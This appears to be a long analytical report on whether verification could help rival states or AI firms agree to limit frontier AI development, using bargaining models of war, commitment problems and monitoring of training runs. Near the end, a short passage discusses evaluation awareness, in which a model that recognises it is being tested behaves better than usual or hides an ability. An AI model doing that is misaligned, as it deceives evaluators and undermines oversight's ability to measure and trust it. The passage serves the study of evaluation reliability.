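# AI verification as a remedy for bargaining failures caused by private information

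## Why rivals who would both gain from a limit may still fail to agree

Verification means checking whether a party's claims about its own weapons, computers or conduct are true. American and Soviet negotiators had to consider it when they limited strategic arms. Researchers and company executives now want to apply it to artificial intelligence, where states and firms compete to build the most capable systems. These researchers and executives hope that rivals who would each accept a limit could agree on one if each could check the other. Whether this would work depends on why such rivals fail to agree, and explanations usually start from a theory of war.

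The political scientist James Fearon set out the theory's central puzzle in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, and both sides know beforehand that it will. Both would have done better to adopt the war's eventual division of territory or power at the start, without fighting. Fearon therefore rejects any account that shows only that each government thought the war worth the losses. A full account must also explain why the two governments failed to reach a settlement that would have avoided those losses. He does not deny that wars can stem from irrational leaders, or from leaders who leave soldiers and citizens to bear the harm, but he sets both cases aside to ask what could stop two rational states from finding a deal.

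### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A takes the whole prize with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A therefore prefers any share above 0.5 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. Both sides do better than fighting if A's share is between 0.5 and 0.7.

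That set of agreements is the bargaining range. If A wins with probability p and the two sides' costs of fighting are a and b, the range runs from p − a to p + b. Its width is the total cost of fighting, a + b, so a deal acceptable to both sides exists whenever fighting costs anything. These costs are measured relative to the stakes, so a side that sees little to gain from winning has a high cost even if it expects little damage.

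Fearon's argument that some settlement is better for both sides than war rests on three assumptions. First, there must be one true probability that a given side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side can enjoy gambling, so each would accept half the prize for certain instead of a coin toss for all of it. Third, the prize must be divisible, or the sides must be able to make up the difference with money or with concessions on something else. Some prizes are hard to divide, such as a throne claimed by two princes, but Fearon thinks most disputes between states involve enough issues to allow a compromise, and he points out that the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska.

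### When A does not know how strong B is

Rivals who are both confident of winning may miss a deal that would benefit both. In Fearon's illustration, two players dispute $100, and fighting over it costs each of them $20. If each is certain of winning, each holds out for at least $80, and no split satisfies both. But they cannot both be right, and two rational players with the same facts should arrive at the same odds. If their estimates differ, at least one of them must have private information, which is something it knows and the other does not. This could be its military capability or its resolve, meaning how much loss or risk it would accept rather than concede.

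In a variant of the earlier example, B knows whether it is weak or strong, but A does not. A wins with probability 0.6 against a weak B, as before, but only 0.3 against a strong B.

| | A's chance of winning | A expects from conflict | B expects from conflict | Shares for A that both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Strong B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

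A bargaining range exists whether B is weak or strong, but the two ranges do not overlap. Suppose A makes a single demand, which B either accepts or answers with conflict, and B accepts when indifferent. Only two demands make sense for A. It can demand 0.7, the most a weak B will concede, and face conflict if B is strong, or it can demand 0.4, which B will accept in either case. Any demand in between would still lead to conflict with a strong B and would gain less from a weak one.

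A's choice depends on q, the probability it puts on B being weak. If A demands 0.7, it gets 0.7 with probability q and 0.2 from conflict otherwise, an average of 0.2 + 0.5q. The safe demand gets A 0.4, so A demands 0.7 whenever q is above 0.4. At q = 0.5, demanding 0.7 gets A an average of 0.45 but leads to conflict half the time, even though both sides would have preferred an available deal to each of those conflicts.

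More generally, A gambles when q exceeds the total cost of conflict divided by the sum of that cost and the gap between A's two chances of winning. In this example, that threshold is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. If conflict cost each side 0.3 instead of 0.1, A would need to be two-thirds sure that B was weak before it gambled. If it cost each side 0.01, A would need to be only about 6 percent sure. Fearon proves, for a version with many possible types of B, that when A's own costs are small enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war. Powell calls this a risk-return trade-off in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

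Now suppose that someone A trusts could truthfully tell A whether B is weak or strong. A would demand 0.7 from a weak B and 0.4 from a strong one, B would accept in either case, and the waste would disappear.

| | A demands 0.7 blind | A demands 0.4 blind | A knows B's strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, facing a weak B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| A, facing a strong B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Weak B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
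| Strong B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A gains from learning B's true strength. The strong B gains nothing, because it ends up with 0.6 whether it fights, accepts the safe demand or proves its strength. The weak B is no worse off if A was going to gamble anyway, but if A was going to play safe, the weak B loses half of what it would have had. Playing safe left no waste to remove, so the information only moves 0.3 from B to A.

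Much of this follows from letting A make the only offer. In Powell's version of the model, too, the side that makes the offer keeps whatever is saved by avoiding war. If B made the offer instead, a B with proven strength could offer A just 0.2 and keep 0.8. Without proof, A would have to suspect that a weak B was making the same offer, and would have reason to refuse it. So a truthful check can make a deal possible and still leave one party with no reason to pay for the check, or with a reason to block it.

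### Why B's word is not enough

A cannot learn whether B is strong by asking, because a weak B has reason to lie. If it passed for strong, it would face the demand of 0.4 and keep 0.6 instead of 0.3. Weak and strong Bs will therefore both claim to be strong, and the claim tells A nothing. Fearon proves that the same is true of any announcement. If making an announcement does not itself reduce B's payoff, and A does not pick its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the overall risk of war does not change.

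German leaders reasoned much like this in July 1914. Russian officials warned them that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, and Russia meant it. But the German secretary of state had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect on German policy.

Actions can persuade a rival when words do not, if they are burdensome enough that a weaker or less determined state might not want to copy them. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and staking a leader's standing at home. These signals are a poor substitute for information that A could trust. Some of them, especially mobilization, raise the risk of the war they are meant to prevent. In the numerical example, a signal would have to leave a weak B worse off by more than 0.3 to deter bluffing,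 but the strong B would not accept any loss to send one because it gains nothing from A's belief.

Rivals may also fail to agree because one cannot prove its strength without helping the other to counter it. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even if Japan attacked at once. He had better grounds for his estimate, since Japan had superior intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew what a decade of reform had done for its own army. Japan repeatedly offered compromises but could not talk Russia out of its confidence. The Russians had no reason to believe a claim of strength without evidence, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have helped Russia to prevent it.

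Fearon is cautious about how often hidden capabilities have caused war. If they often had, the records of past crises should include cases of leaders lowering their estimates of their own chances of victory when an opponent stood firm. Fearon knew of no clear case, although leaders often revise their view of an opponent's resolve. Disagreements about strength may arise more from governments interpreting the same facts differently, and a verifier can do less to resolve those disagreements by supplying a missing fact.

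### From war to an AI race

Without an agreement, the two sides race, each developing AI as fast as it can. The prize is the commercial or strategic advantage of getting ahead, and A's chance of winning the race takes the place of its chance of winning the war. Racing uses up money and, above all, is dangerous because both sides are rushing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models two states this way. They can cooperate or race, and racing carries a significant risk of a catastrophe that would severely harm both, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over the AI systems.

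The economist Li Gan (2026) builds a model with a similar structure in *Agreements Have a Clock*. A country that holds back alone is left exposed, but both countries gain if both hold back. Gan's illustrative scenario assumes a 75 percent chance that full-speed development ends in catastrophe, with 25 percent as a lower case. Gan does not offer these figures as estimates, but they show how much the bargaining range depends on the cost term. A government that believed the higher figure would see a very wide bargaining range. One that thought the danger negligible would see a narrow range and, by the arithmetic above, would be much more willing to gamble on a harsh demand.

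The two sides bargain over the terms of the limit, including how high the cap is, when it starts, and whether the leader keeps its lead. These terms affect how much of the advantage each side gets. In Gan's scenario, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a rival that has stopped, so the leader would lose its lead if it alone paused for a long time, but would largely keep it if both paused.

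In the example, A is the leader in frontier AI and B is the laggard. A does not know whether B is far behind or has a strong secret model. A can propose terms that lock in a large lead, which B would accept if it were far behind but reject in favor of racing if it were close. Or A can propose milder terms that B would accept in either case. A cannot rely on B's assurance that it has nearly caught up, because B would say the same if it were far behind. Two companies could face the same problem.

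Some AI competitors say they want to slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country faces strong competitive pressure not to slow alone, and that the tools for slowing together do not yet exist. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other on September 12. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the first to do so, also said that American firms could slow only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would pull ahead.

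Others did not take these statements at face value. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their call for a slowdown was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season ploy. Beijing dismissed Amodei's plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). That reaction is weaker evidence of disbelief than it looks, because Amodei's essay also urged Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China, which gave Beijing another reason to object.

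It is also unclear whether private information is the main obstacle between the United States and China. President Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), and has announced a voluntary accord with six American companies. A government that expects to win the AI race and sees little danger in it has little reason to seek a deal, however much it knows about its rival.

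### The intermediary, the verdict and the reference agreement

In 1904, Japan had no intermediary that could examine its plans and vouch for its odds without passing the plans on. An intermediary is a person, institution or AI system that examines secret evidence for the parties and reports only what they agreed it may report. This limited report is the verdict. In the numerical example, the verdict would be "weak" or "strong". Under a treaty, it might be "compliant" or "not compliant", without revealing what the intermediary saw.

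The AI industry has begun to build something close to this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. He called this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had started work by November. Their job is broader than giving a rival a one-word answer, since it includes reporting incidents and helping to assess whether models are safe.

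Under what this report calls the reference agreement, two rivals must declare every training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. The intermediary would confirm that each side's declarations are complete, without telling the other side what the declared runs are for.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps) and prohibit those above 10^24. Sixteen H100s, which are advanced AI chips, would reach the lower threshold in about a week. The upper threshold is about a third of the computation that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The drafters would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they limit computation instead. There is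 no consensus on the thresholds. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), only four name a threshold, and the level above which they would ban training outright ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

Even after a truthful verdict, a deal can fail because of a commitment problem, which arises when one side will later have reason to break the deal and nothing can bind it to its promise. Two rivals can therefore know each other's strength exactly and still refuse to sign. Powell thinks formal studies of war have neglected commitment problems in favor of private information.

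## Telling an information problem from a commitment problem

One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask what both sides would do if they knew, at no cost and without error, every fact about the present, including each other's computers, models, training runs and tolerance for risk. If they would sign a limit and keep to it, private information was the obstacle, and a verifier that supplied even some of those facts might help. If they would still refuse to sign, or would sign and soon break the deal, verifying present facts is the wrong remedy.

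Powell makes the same distinction between information and commitment problems, but expects many real disputes to involve both, so an oracle would often remove only part of the danger.

### When knowing more does not bring peace

For much of the 1930s, British leaders did not know how far Hitler's ambitions went, and Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. Powell thinks war became more likely as Britain learned more about those ambitions. This is nearly the opposite of a war caused by ignorance, which would have come because Britain and France underestimated what it would take to satisfy Hitler and offered too little. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain grew more confident that it faced a rival it was unwilling to satisfy. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really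 wanted land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

Hitler was also unsure about Britain. He ordered an attack on Poland for 26 August 1939 and canceled it within four hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. Powell accepts that better information might have changed the date of the war. But by the summer of 1940 Hitler knew that Britain was standing firm, and he attacked it for that reason. Powell admits that whether Britain and Germany would have fought under complete information is a counterfactual judgment.

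Private information is also a poor explanation for why long civil wars continue, though it may explain why some of them start. Fighters usually learn each other's strength and resolve within a few years, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

### A deal that fails with nothing hidden

Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a conflict now takes it in both. A would win now with probability 0.7, and fighting reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to A. Both sides know these numbers and know that A's chance of winning will be lower next period.

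To keep A from fighting, B can give it the whole prize this period and promise it a share of the next period's. But B will keep that promise only if it gets at least as much as it would by fighting. If A's chance of winning falls to 0.3 next period, B could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting then, so it would leave A at most 0.4. A can therefore get up to 1.4 from peace, which is more than the 1.3 it would get by fighting now. If A's chance falls to 0.1, B could get 0.8 by fighting and would leave A at most 0.2. A can then get at most 1.2 from peace, so it fights now.

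| A's chance next period | B expects from fighting then | Most B would leave A then | Most A can get from peace | A expects from fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

In the second case, A expects 1.3 from the conflict and B expects 0.5, although they had 2 to share. Both would do better if B gave A everything now and 0.4 next period, for totals of 1.4 and 0.6. B would gladly promise this, but A can see in advance that B could get 0.8 next period by fighting, more than the 0.6 the promise leaves it. No promise by B can prevent the conflict, and the oracle cannot help because neither side is hiding anything.

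### Powell's condition

Powell's general result is that conflict follows when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus from one period to the next. The surplus is everything there is to divide, minus what each side could secure for itself by fighting. If V is the total, M_A and M_B are what A and B can secure by fighting, and B is the side growing stronger, the condition is:

δM_B(next period) − M_B(now) > V − [M_A(now) + M_B(now)]

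Here δ is the weight the sides put on the next period relative to this one, which is 1 in the example. B can secure 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 by fighting now. If its chance of winning rises to 0.9, it can secure 0.8 next period, a shift of 0.3. The deal fails because this shift is larger than the surplus, which is 2 − 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.2. If B's chance rises only to 0.7, the shift is 0.1 and the deal can survive. The breaking point comes when B's chance next period is 0.8 and A's is 0.2.

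A's chance of winning has to fall a long way to cause a fight in this example because B can hand over half of the total before the shift. If the prize recurs over many periods and both sides are patient, one period's payment is only a small part of the total value. The declining side then fights if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that conflict destroys. When conflict destroys a tenth of the prize, a sudden fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. The same fall spread over several periods might not cause a fight, because the sides could adjust their terms after each smaller shift.

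The more destructive a conflict would be, the further a side must expect its chance of winning to fall before it has reason to fight now. If conflict destroys a quarter of the prize, the fall must exceed 33 percentage points. If it destroys half or more, no fall is large enough, since a chance of winning cannot drop by more than 100 points. In this model, if two governments both believed Gan's illustrative 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a full-speed race, fear of falling behind later would not alone give them a reason to start one.

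Powell shows that the same mechanism is at work when striking first brings an advantage, because a side that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike. It also applies when the sides bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Computing capacity is a source of power too, and a leader that gives some up will bargain from a weaker position next time. But a 1996 model by Fearon, which Powell extends, suggests that rivals can make a long series of such concessions without fighting if each one changes the balance only slightly. The danger comes from a large, sudden shift, such as the loss of a mountain pass. This result would favor lowering a cap on training in small steps, provided capability does not jump at some level of computation.

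Even if a lead in AI cannot be shared because only one side can be first, Powell argues that the sides could draw lots, with the same odds each would have in a conflict, and avoid the losses from fighting. But nothing would oblige the loser to accept the result. Indivisibility is therefore also a commitment problem, and the oracle cannot fix it.

Powell describes two other causes of conflict that don't require a shift in power between the states. The first is that a leader may fight because victory would help them stay in office, even when their country would do better to settle. The second is that keeping the peace can be too expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. An AI agreement could run into similar trouble if each side kept an expensive program on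 standby in case the other broke the agreement. Verification might help with this second problem if it gave both sides enough confidence to keep less in reserve.

### Monitoring acts that have not happened yet

The two-period example takes A's decline as given. If A declines because B chooses to arm, A may be able to deter B from arming. Debs and Monteiro (2014) model this case in *Known Unknowns*. B decides whether to pay for weapons that would make it stronger in the next period. A receives a signal that may reveal the arming, then either makes an offer or launches a preventive war that stops the weapons from arriving.

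If A is certain to detect B's arming immediately, and would rather attack than let it succeed, B has no reason to arm. It would pay for the weapons and get a war instead of a stronger position. So B doesn't arm, A can safely wait, and the two remain at peace even though B has made no binding promise.

When monitoring is less reliable, B weighs what it would gain by arming undetected against what the weapons cost. Suppose arming would raise B's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.9, and so raise what it could get next period by 0.6, and the weapons cost 0.15. B holds back if 0.6 times its chance of escaping detection is no more than 0.15. That chance can be at most one in four, so A must be able to detect arming at least three times in four.

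If A would detect arming by B only half the time, then in the model's equilibrium B arms half the time. A always attacks when it detects arming, and it also attacks half the time when it detects nothing, because detecting nothing is only weak evidence that B has not armed. War breaks out 62.5 percent of the time, and in 40 percent of those wars B had not armed. Better monitoring reduces both the chance of war and the share of wars in which B had not armed.

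This changes how to apply the oracle test. Because a rival might start arming the morning after signing, an oracle could sustain the deal only if it kept answering after that day. For the reference agreement, a complete and truthful list of today's training runs is therefore worth much less than a reliable way to notice undeclared runs that start later.

Monitoring works here only because A would act on what it saw. If war would hurt A more than B's arming would, A would not attack, and B would arm even though A could see it. In a longer version of the model, A's choice also depends on how long a war would set B back, since A gains little from stopping a program that B can soon restart. Between nuclear powers, preventive war may be too dangerous to serve as the punishment for an illegal training run. The threat would then have to be something the injured side would actually do, such as resuming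 its own training.

### Whether AI would shift power too fast for a deal

The case for treating commitment as the larger problem in AI starts from the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems help build systems that are even better at AI research. They think the early stages are arguably visible already in how much AI engineering relies on coding agents. Through this loop, a small lead could quickly grow into the kind of large, rapid shift that Powell's condition describes.

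*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (Delaney, September 2025) applies Fearon's theory of war to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across every strategically important field. Delaney thinks a country that develops it alone is more likely than not to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no rival could match it militarily. Other countries could then no longer punish it for breaking earlier treaties, so those treaties would stop constraining it. They might be content with a share of the wealth if the winner could guarantee their safety. Because it can't, they have a reason to attack before it gains that advantage.

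The declining side in this argument is the laggard, whose chance of prevailing is poor today and will soon be close to zero. Under a limit on training, the leader may instead fear decline, because the laggard can use the time to build computing capacity or copy the leader's methods and then leave the agreement in a stronger position. Either fear can prevent a deal, and telling the fearful side more about its rival's current projects may make it more afraid. Delaney, who generally favors transparency, concedes that it could backfire in this way.

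Three months later, Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimated probabilities for a related claim by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect great powers to sabotage any rival that races for superintelligence. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone reached superintelligence. If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China would act forcefully enough to delay American development by at least six months. If it did, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. These are one analyst's guesses, and they are not quite independent, since China's willingness to act depends on what it expects the United States to do.

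Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do in advance that would still bind it once it had a decisive advantage. One possibility is to build the AI so that it refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks attempts to build a successor without that safeguard, though Washington may not want to constrain itself that much. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes such measures as more promising where rivals are unsure whether the United States would gain a decisive advantage or abuse it.

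Uncertainty about the future may also make conflict less likely than Powell's condition suggests. His model assumes that both sides know how power will shift. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states instead estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in that model, but fewer than the standard models predict. Governments trying to forecast AI face similar uncertainty, with little past experience to go on.

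### Fearon's case that nuclear weapons limit the shift

Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power between nuclear states as much as this argument requires ("One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, he argues, a country would need AI that enabled either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them.

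A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. It would involve thousands of steps that nobody could test under real conditions, so Fearon does not see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the odds of success. The target could make the task harder by using decoys or hiding weapons inside the attacker's own country. Missiles that change course unpredictably could overwhelm a defensive shield, and a state whose missiles could not get through could smuggle in small bombs instead.

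A huge economic or technical lead gives a state surprisingly little advantage over a rival that can still retaliate. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares older contests between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. Contests between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can hold out against a stronger opponent.

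He concedes that AI might weaken today's nuclear forces enough to start a costly and dangerous arms race before states restored their deterrents. He also concedes that it could help the side that exploited it first to seize territory that was not vital to a nuclear rival, or to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he considers such powers fanciful.

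In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe AI can do than on what it can do. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point in reply to Fearon, arguing that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. The oracle would only partly help against such fears. A government could use it to learn that its rival has no superintelligence today, but not whether a future one could find every submarine.

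### What a verifier would have to do in each case

If Delaney is right about the size of the shift, a verifier has to keep monitoring after the agreement is signed and report a violation while the other side can still respond. Delaney expects the transition to superintelligence to take months to years, which would probably leave enough time to detect a violation and respond. If it took weeks, even an accurate report might come too late for the other side to respond.

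But unlike a territorial settlement, a limit on training can slow the shift that makes the deal unsafe. In the two-period example, a cap that kept A's chance at 0.2 or higher would make peace at least as good for A as fighting. To get B to obey the cap, A would still need the kind of monitoring and credible threat that Debs and Monteiro describe. Delaney similarly concludes that mutual sabotage could settle into a stable standoff only if each side could confirm that the other was complying.

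If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that is behind in AI can protect its vital interests whatever happens in AI. The shift in power it fears is then smaller and more likely to stay below the bargaining surplus, so private information makes up more of the obstacle to a deal. Confirming present facts would be more useful, and verification would not need to be as fast. But some of the most important facts in a nuclear auction concern how much risk each side would accept, and counting chips or training runs reveals little about that.

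Fearon's argument does not apply to companies, which have no nuclear weapons and could lose a market to a faster rival within months. But two companies in the same country, unlike two states, have a government that could enforce an agreement between them. If the government were willing to do so, the commitment problem would shrink, and the verifier's main remaining task would be to show the government who had broken the rules.

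## Capabilities that the developers themselves do not know

An intermediary can pass on only what somebody knows or can measure. Developers often cannot say exactly what their own models can do, and nobody can examine a model that does not exist yet.

How much this harms a deal depends on who is ignorant. If B knows its own strength and A does not, they face the private information problem from the earlier example. But both sides may be ignorant of B's strength, or they may be unsure and hold beliefs that cannot both be right.

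### When neither side knows

Suppose A's chance of winning is either 0.3 or 0.9, and both sides think these equally likely, so both put A's chance at 0.6. With conflict costs of 0.1 each, the bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.7, the same as in the first example, where both knew that A's chance was 0.6. Because the winner takes the whole prize, a 0.6 chance of winning is worth the same whether it is exact or an average.

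| What the sides believe about A's chance of winning | A expects from conflict | B expects from conflict | Shares for A that both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know it is 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Both think 0.3 and 0.9 equally likely | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| A has learned it is 0.9, B still thinks 0.3 and 0.9 equally likely | 0.8 | 0.3 | None until B learns it too |
| A believes it is 0.7, B believes it is 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | None |

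Bargaining can fail when only one side learns what its models can do. Suppose A privately tests its models and learns whether its chance of winning is 0.9 or 0.3. B knows about the test but not the result, and makes a single offer. A will refuse anything below 0.8 if its chance is 0.9, but will accept 0.2 if its chance is 0.3. Offering 0.8 leaves B with 0.2 for certain, while offering 0.2 leaves B with 0.8 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 0.4. B therefore offers 0.2, which leads to conflict half the time. Without the test, B would have offered 0.5 and A would have accepted. Two equally uninformed rivals thus have a reason to sign an agreement before either learns more.

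### When both expect to win

In the table's last row, each side puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 and expects conflict to cost it 0.1, so each demands at least 0.6 of a prize worth 1, and no deal can satisfy both. This happens whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 by more than the total cost of conflict. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.4 would also rule out a deal, even though one is below one half. If conflict cost each side 0.2, an even split would just satisfy both.

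Political scientists call this mutual optimism, and the historian Geoffrey Blainey made it one of the best-known explanations of war. But Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that rational leaders could not fight for this reason, and illustrate why with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nobody wins or pays anything.

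A player who thought only about their own die would play with a 4, 5 or 6. But Alice should realize that Bob will not play with less than a 4, so her 4 can at best tie, and she should play only with a 5 or 6. Bob reasons the same way, so a 5 cannot win either. Two players who both hold a 6 would tie and lose the fee, so neither ever plays. Similarly, a rival's willingness to fight is evidence that it is strong.

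Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this result. It assumes that the two sides start from the same odds and differ only in what they have learned since, and that either side can avoid war by choosing a settlement. The result holds even if leaders ignore some bad news.

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar object to requiring consent, because it lets one side impose peace on a rival that would do better fighting. They prefer models like the earlier one with a weak or strong B, where war occurs exactly when A is confident enough to make a harsh demand and B is strong enough to refuse it. Fey and Ramsay had already answered that A is no longer optimistic when the fighting starts, because A has learned from B's refusal that B is strong.

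Slantchev and Tarar show that this answer depends on B having only two possible strengths. Suppose B's chance of winning could be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and A puts the probability of the strongest type at 30 percent and of the middle type at a third. If B refuses A's lowest offer, A can rule out the weakest type, but the probability of the strongest rises only to 47 percent. If war costs each side 0.1, A would still rather make an intermediate offer, which the strongest B would refuse, than offer enough to be sure of peace.

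*Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) replies that only B has a secret in this model, so the optimism is not really mutual. If both sides have secrets and either can start a war, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. The paper compares this to finding two students in their shared office with the light on, which does not show that it took both of them to switch it on.

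Much of this dispute concerns what counts as mutual optimism. Fey and Ramsay argue that two rational sides who start from the same estimate of the odds could not both remain confident of winning after taking full account of each other's willingness to fight. They do not deny that private information can lead to war, and their argument does not rule out the earlier example of A's gamble.

### Where different beliefs come from

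Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, drop the assumption that both sides start with the same odds. In their model, two nations disagree from the outset about who would win, and this can cause war. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that this explains war little better than saying that nations fight because they like to. They argue that if differences in education, culture and experience cause the disagreement, these are differences in information and belong in the model. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, defend their approach as a useful way to study how rational opponents who disagree might settle during a war.

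If the two sides disagree because each has secret evidence, as Fey and Ramsay argue, an intermediary could do more to help, because it could pool that evidence. If they interpret the same evidence differently, showing it to both may not lead them to agree.

Even when two countries start with the same odds, learning a single true fact can make their beliefs diverge. In one of Fey and Ramsay's examples, two countries agree that one side has a one in three chance of winning. Both then learn that a particular scenario is false. One country had already ruled it out and keeps its estimate, but the other had considered it one of three possibilities and raises its estimate to one in two.

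If the victory were B's and only B revised its estimate, B would put its own chance of winning at one half while A still put it at one third. With conflict costs of 0.1 each, the bargaining range would shrink from 0.2 to about 0.03. The two countries' beliefs would eventually converge if both learned enough, so a fuller report would undo the harm that a partial one can cause.

Forecasts of AI suggest that people who see much the same public evidence can disagree widely. In a September 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Sarah Kreps assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as AI that can reason, learn and plan across many fields, is 15 to 30 years away. Some of this gap comes from different definitions, but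 two governments advised by these experts would value a limit very differently.

### Why a developer may not know what its model can do

A model's benchmark score depends on the instructions, tools and computation it has when it answers. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same day, scored 161.7. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 3-point difference equals about two and a half months of progress. A developer that has not found the best way to use its model does not know how capable the model is, and a rival that stole it might find out first.

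Measurement error adds to the uncertainty. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90 percent range from 159.3 to 165.8. That range spans five and a half months of progress, almost the whole six-month lead in Gan's scenario. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, scored 157.3. An intermediary that relied on this index could tell that Fable 5 was probably ahead of Kimi K3, but could not estimate the lead in months very precisely.

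Outside testers often have less access to a model than its developer does. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that many can only question a model and read its answers, without examining its internal workings. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little access and time, testers may miss a dangerous ability or overstate one.

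Safeguards can also distort test results. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5, about 8 percent of the tasks triggered a switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Outsiders could not test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. An intermediary would also need access to unreleased models, where a secret lead would most likely be.

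A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It might then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability. More questions of the same kind may not help, because the model may recognize those too. Testers with access to the model's internal workings can also look there for abilities and behavior that its answers don't reveal.

Abilities that tests miss do the most harm to bargaining when only one side knows about them. In the earlier example, A wins with probability 0.6 against a weak B and 0.3 against a strong one. Suppose the two types are equally likely, and a test detects a strong B only half the time but never mistakes a weak B for a strong one. After a result of "weak", the chance that B is weak is two in three.

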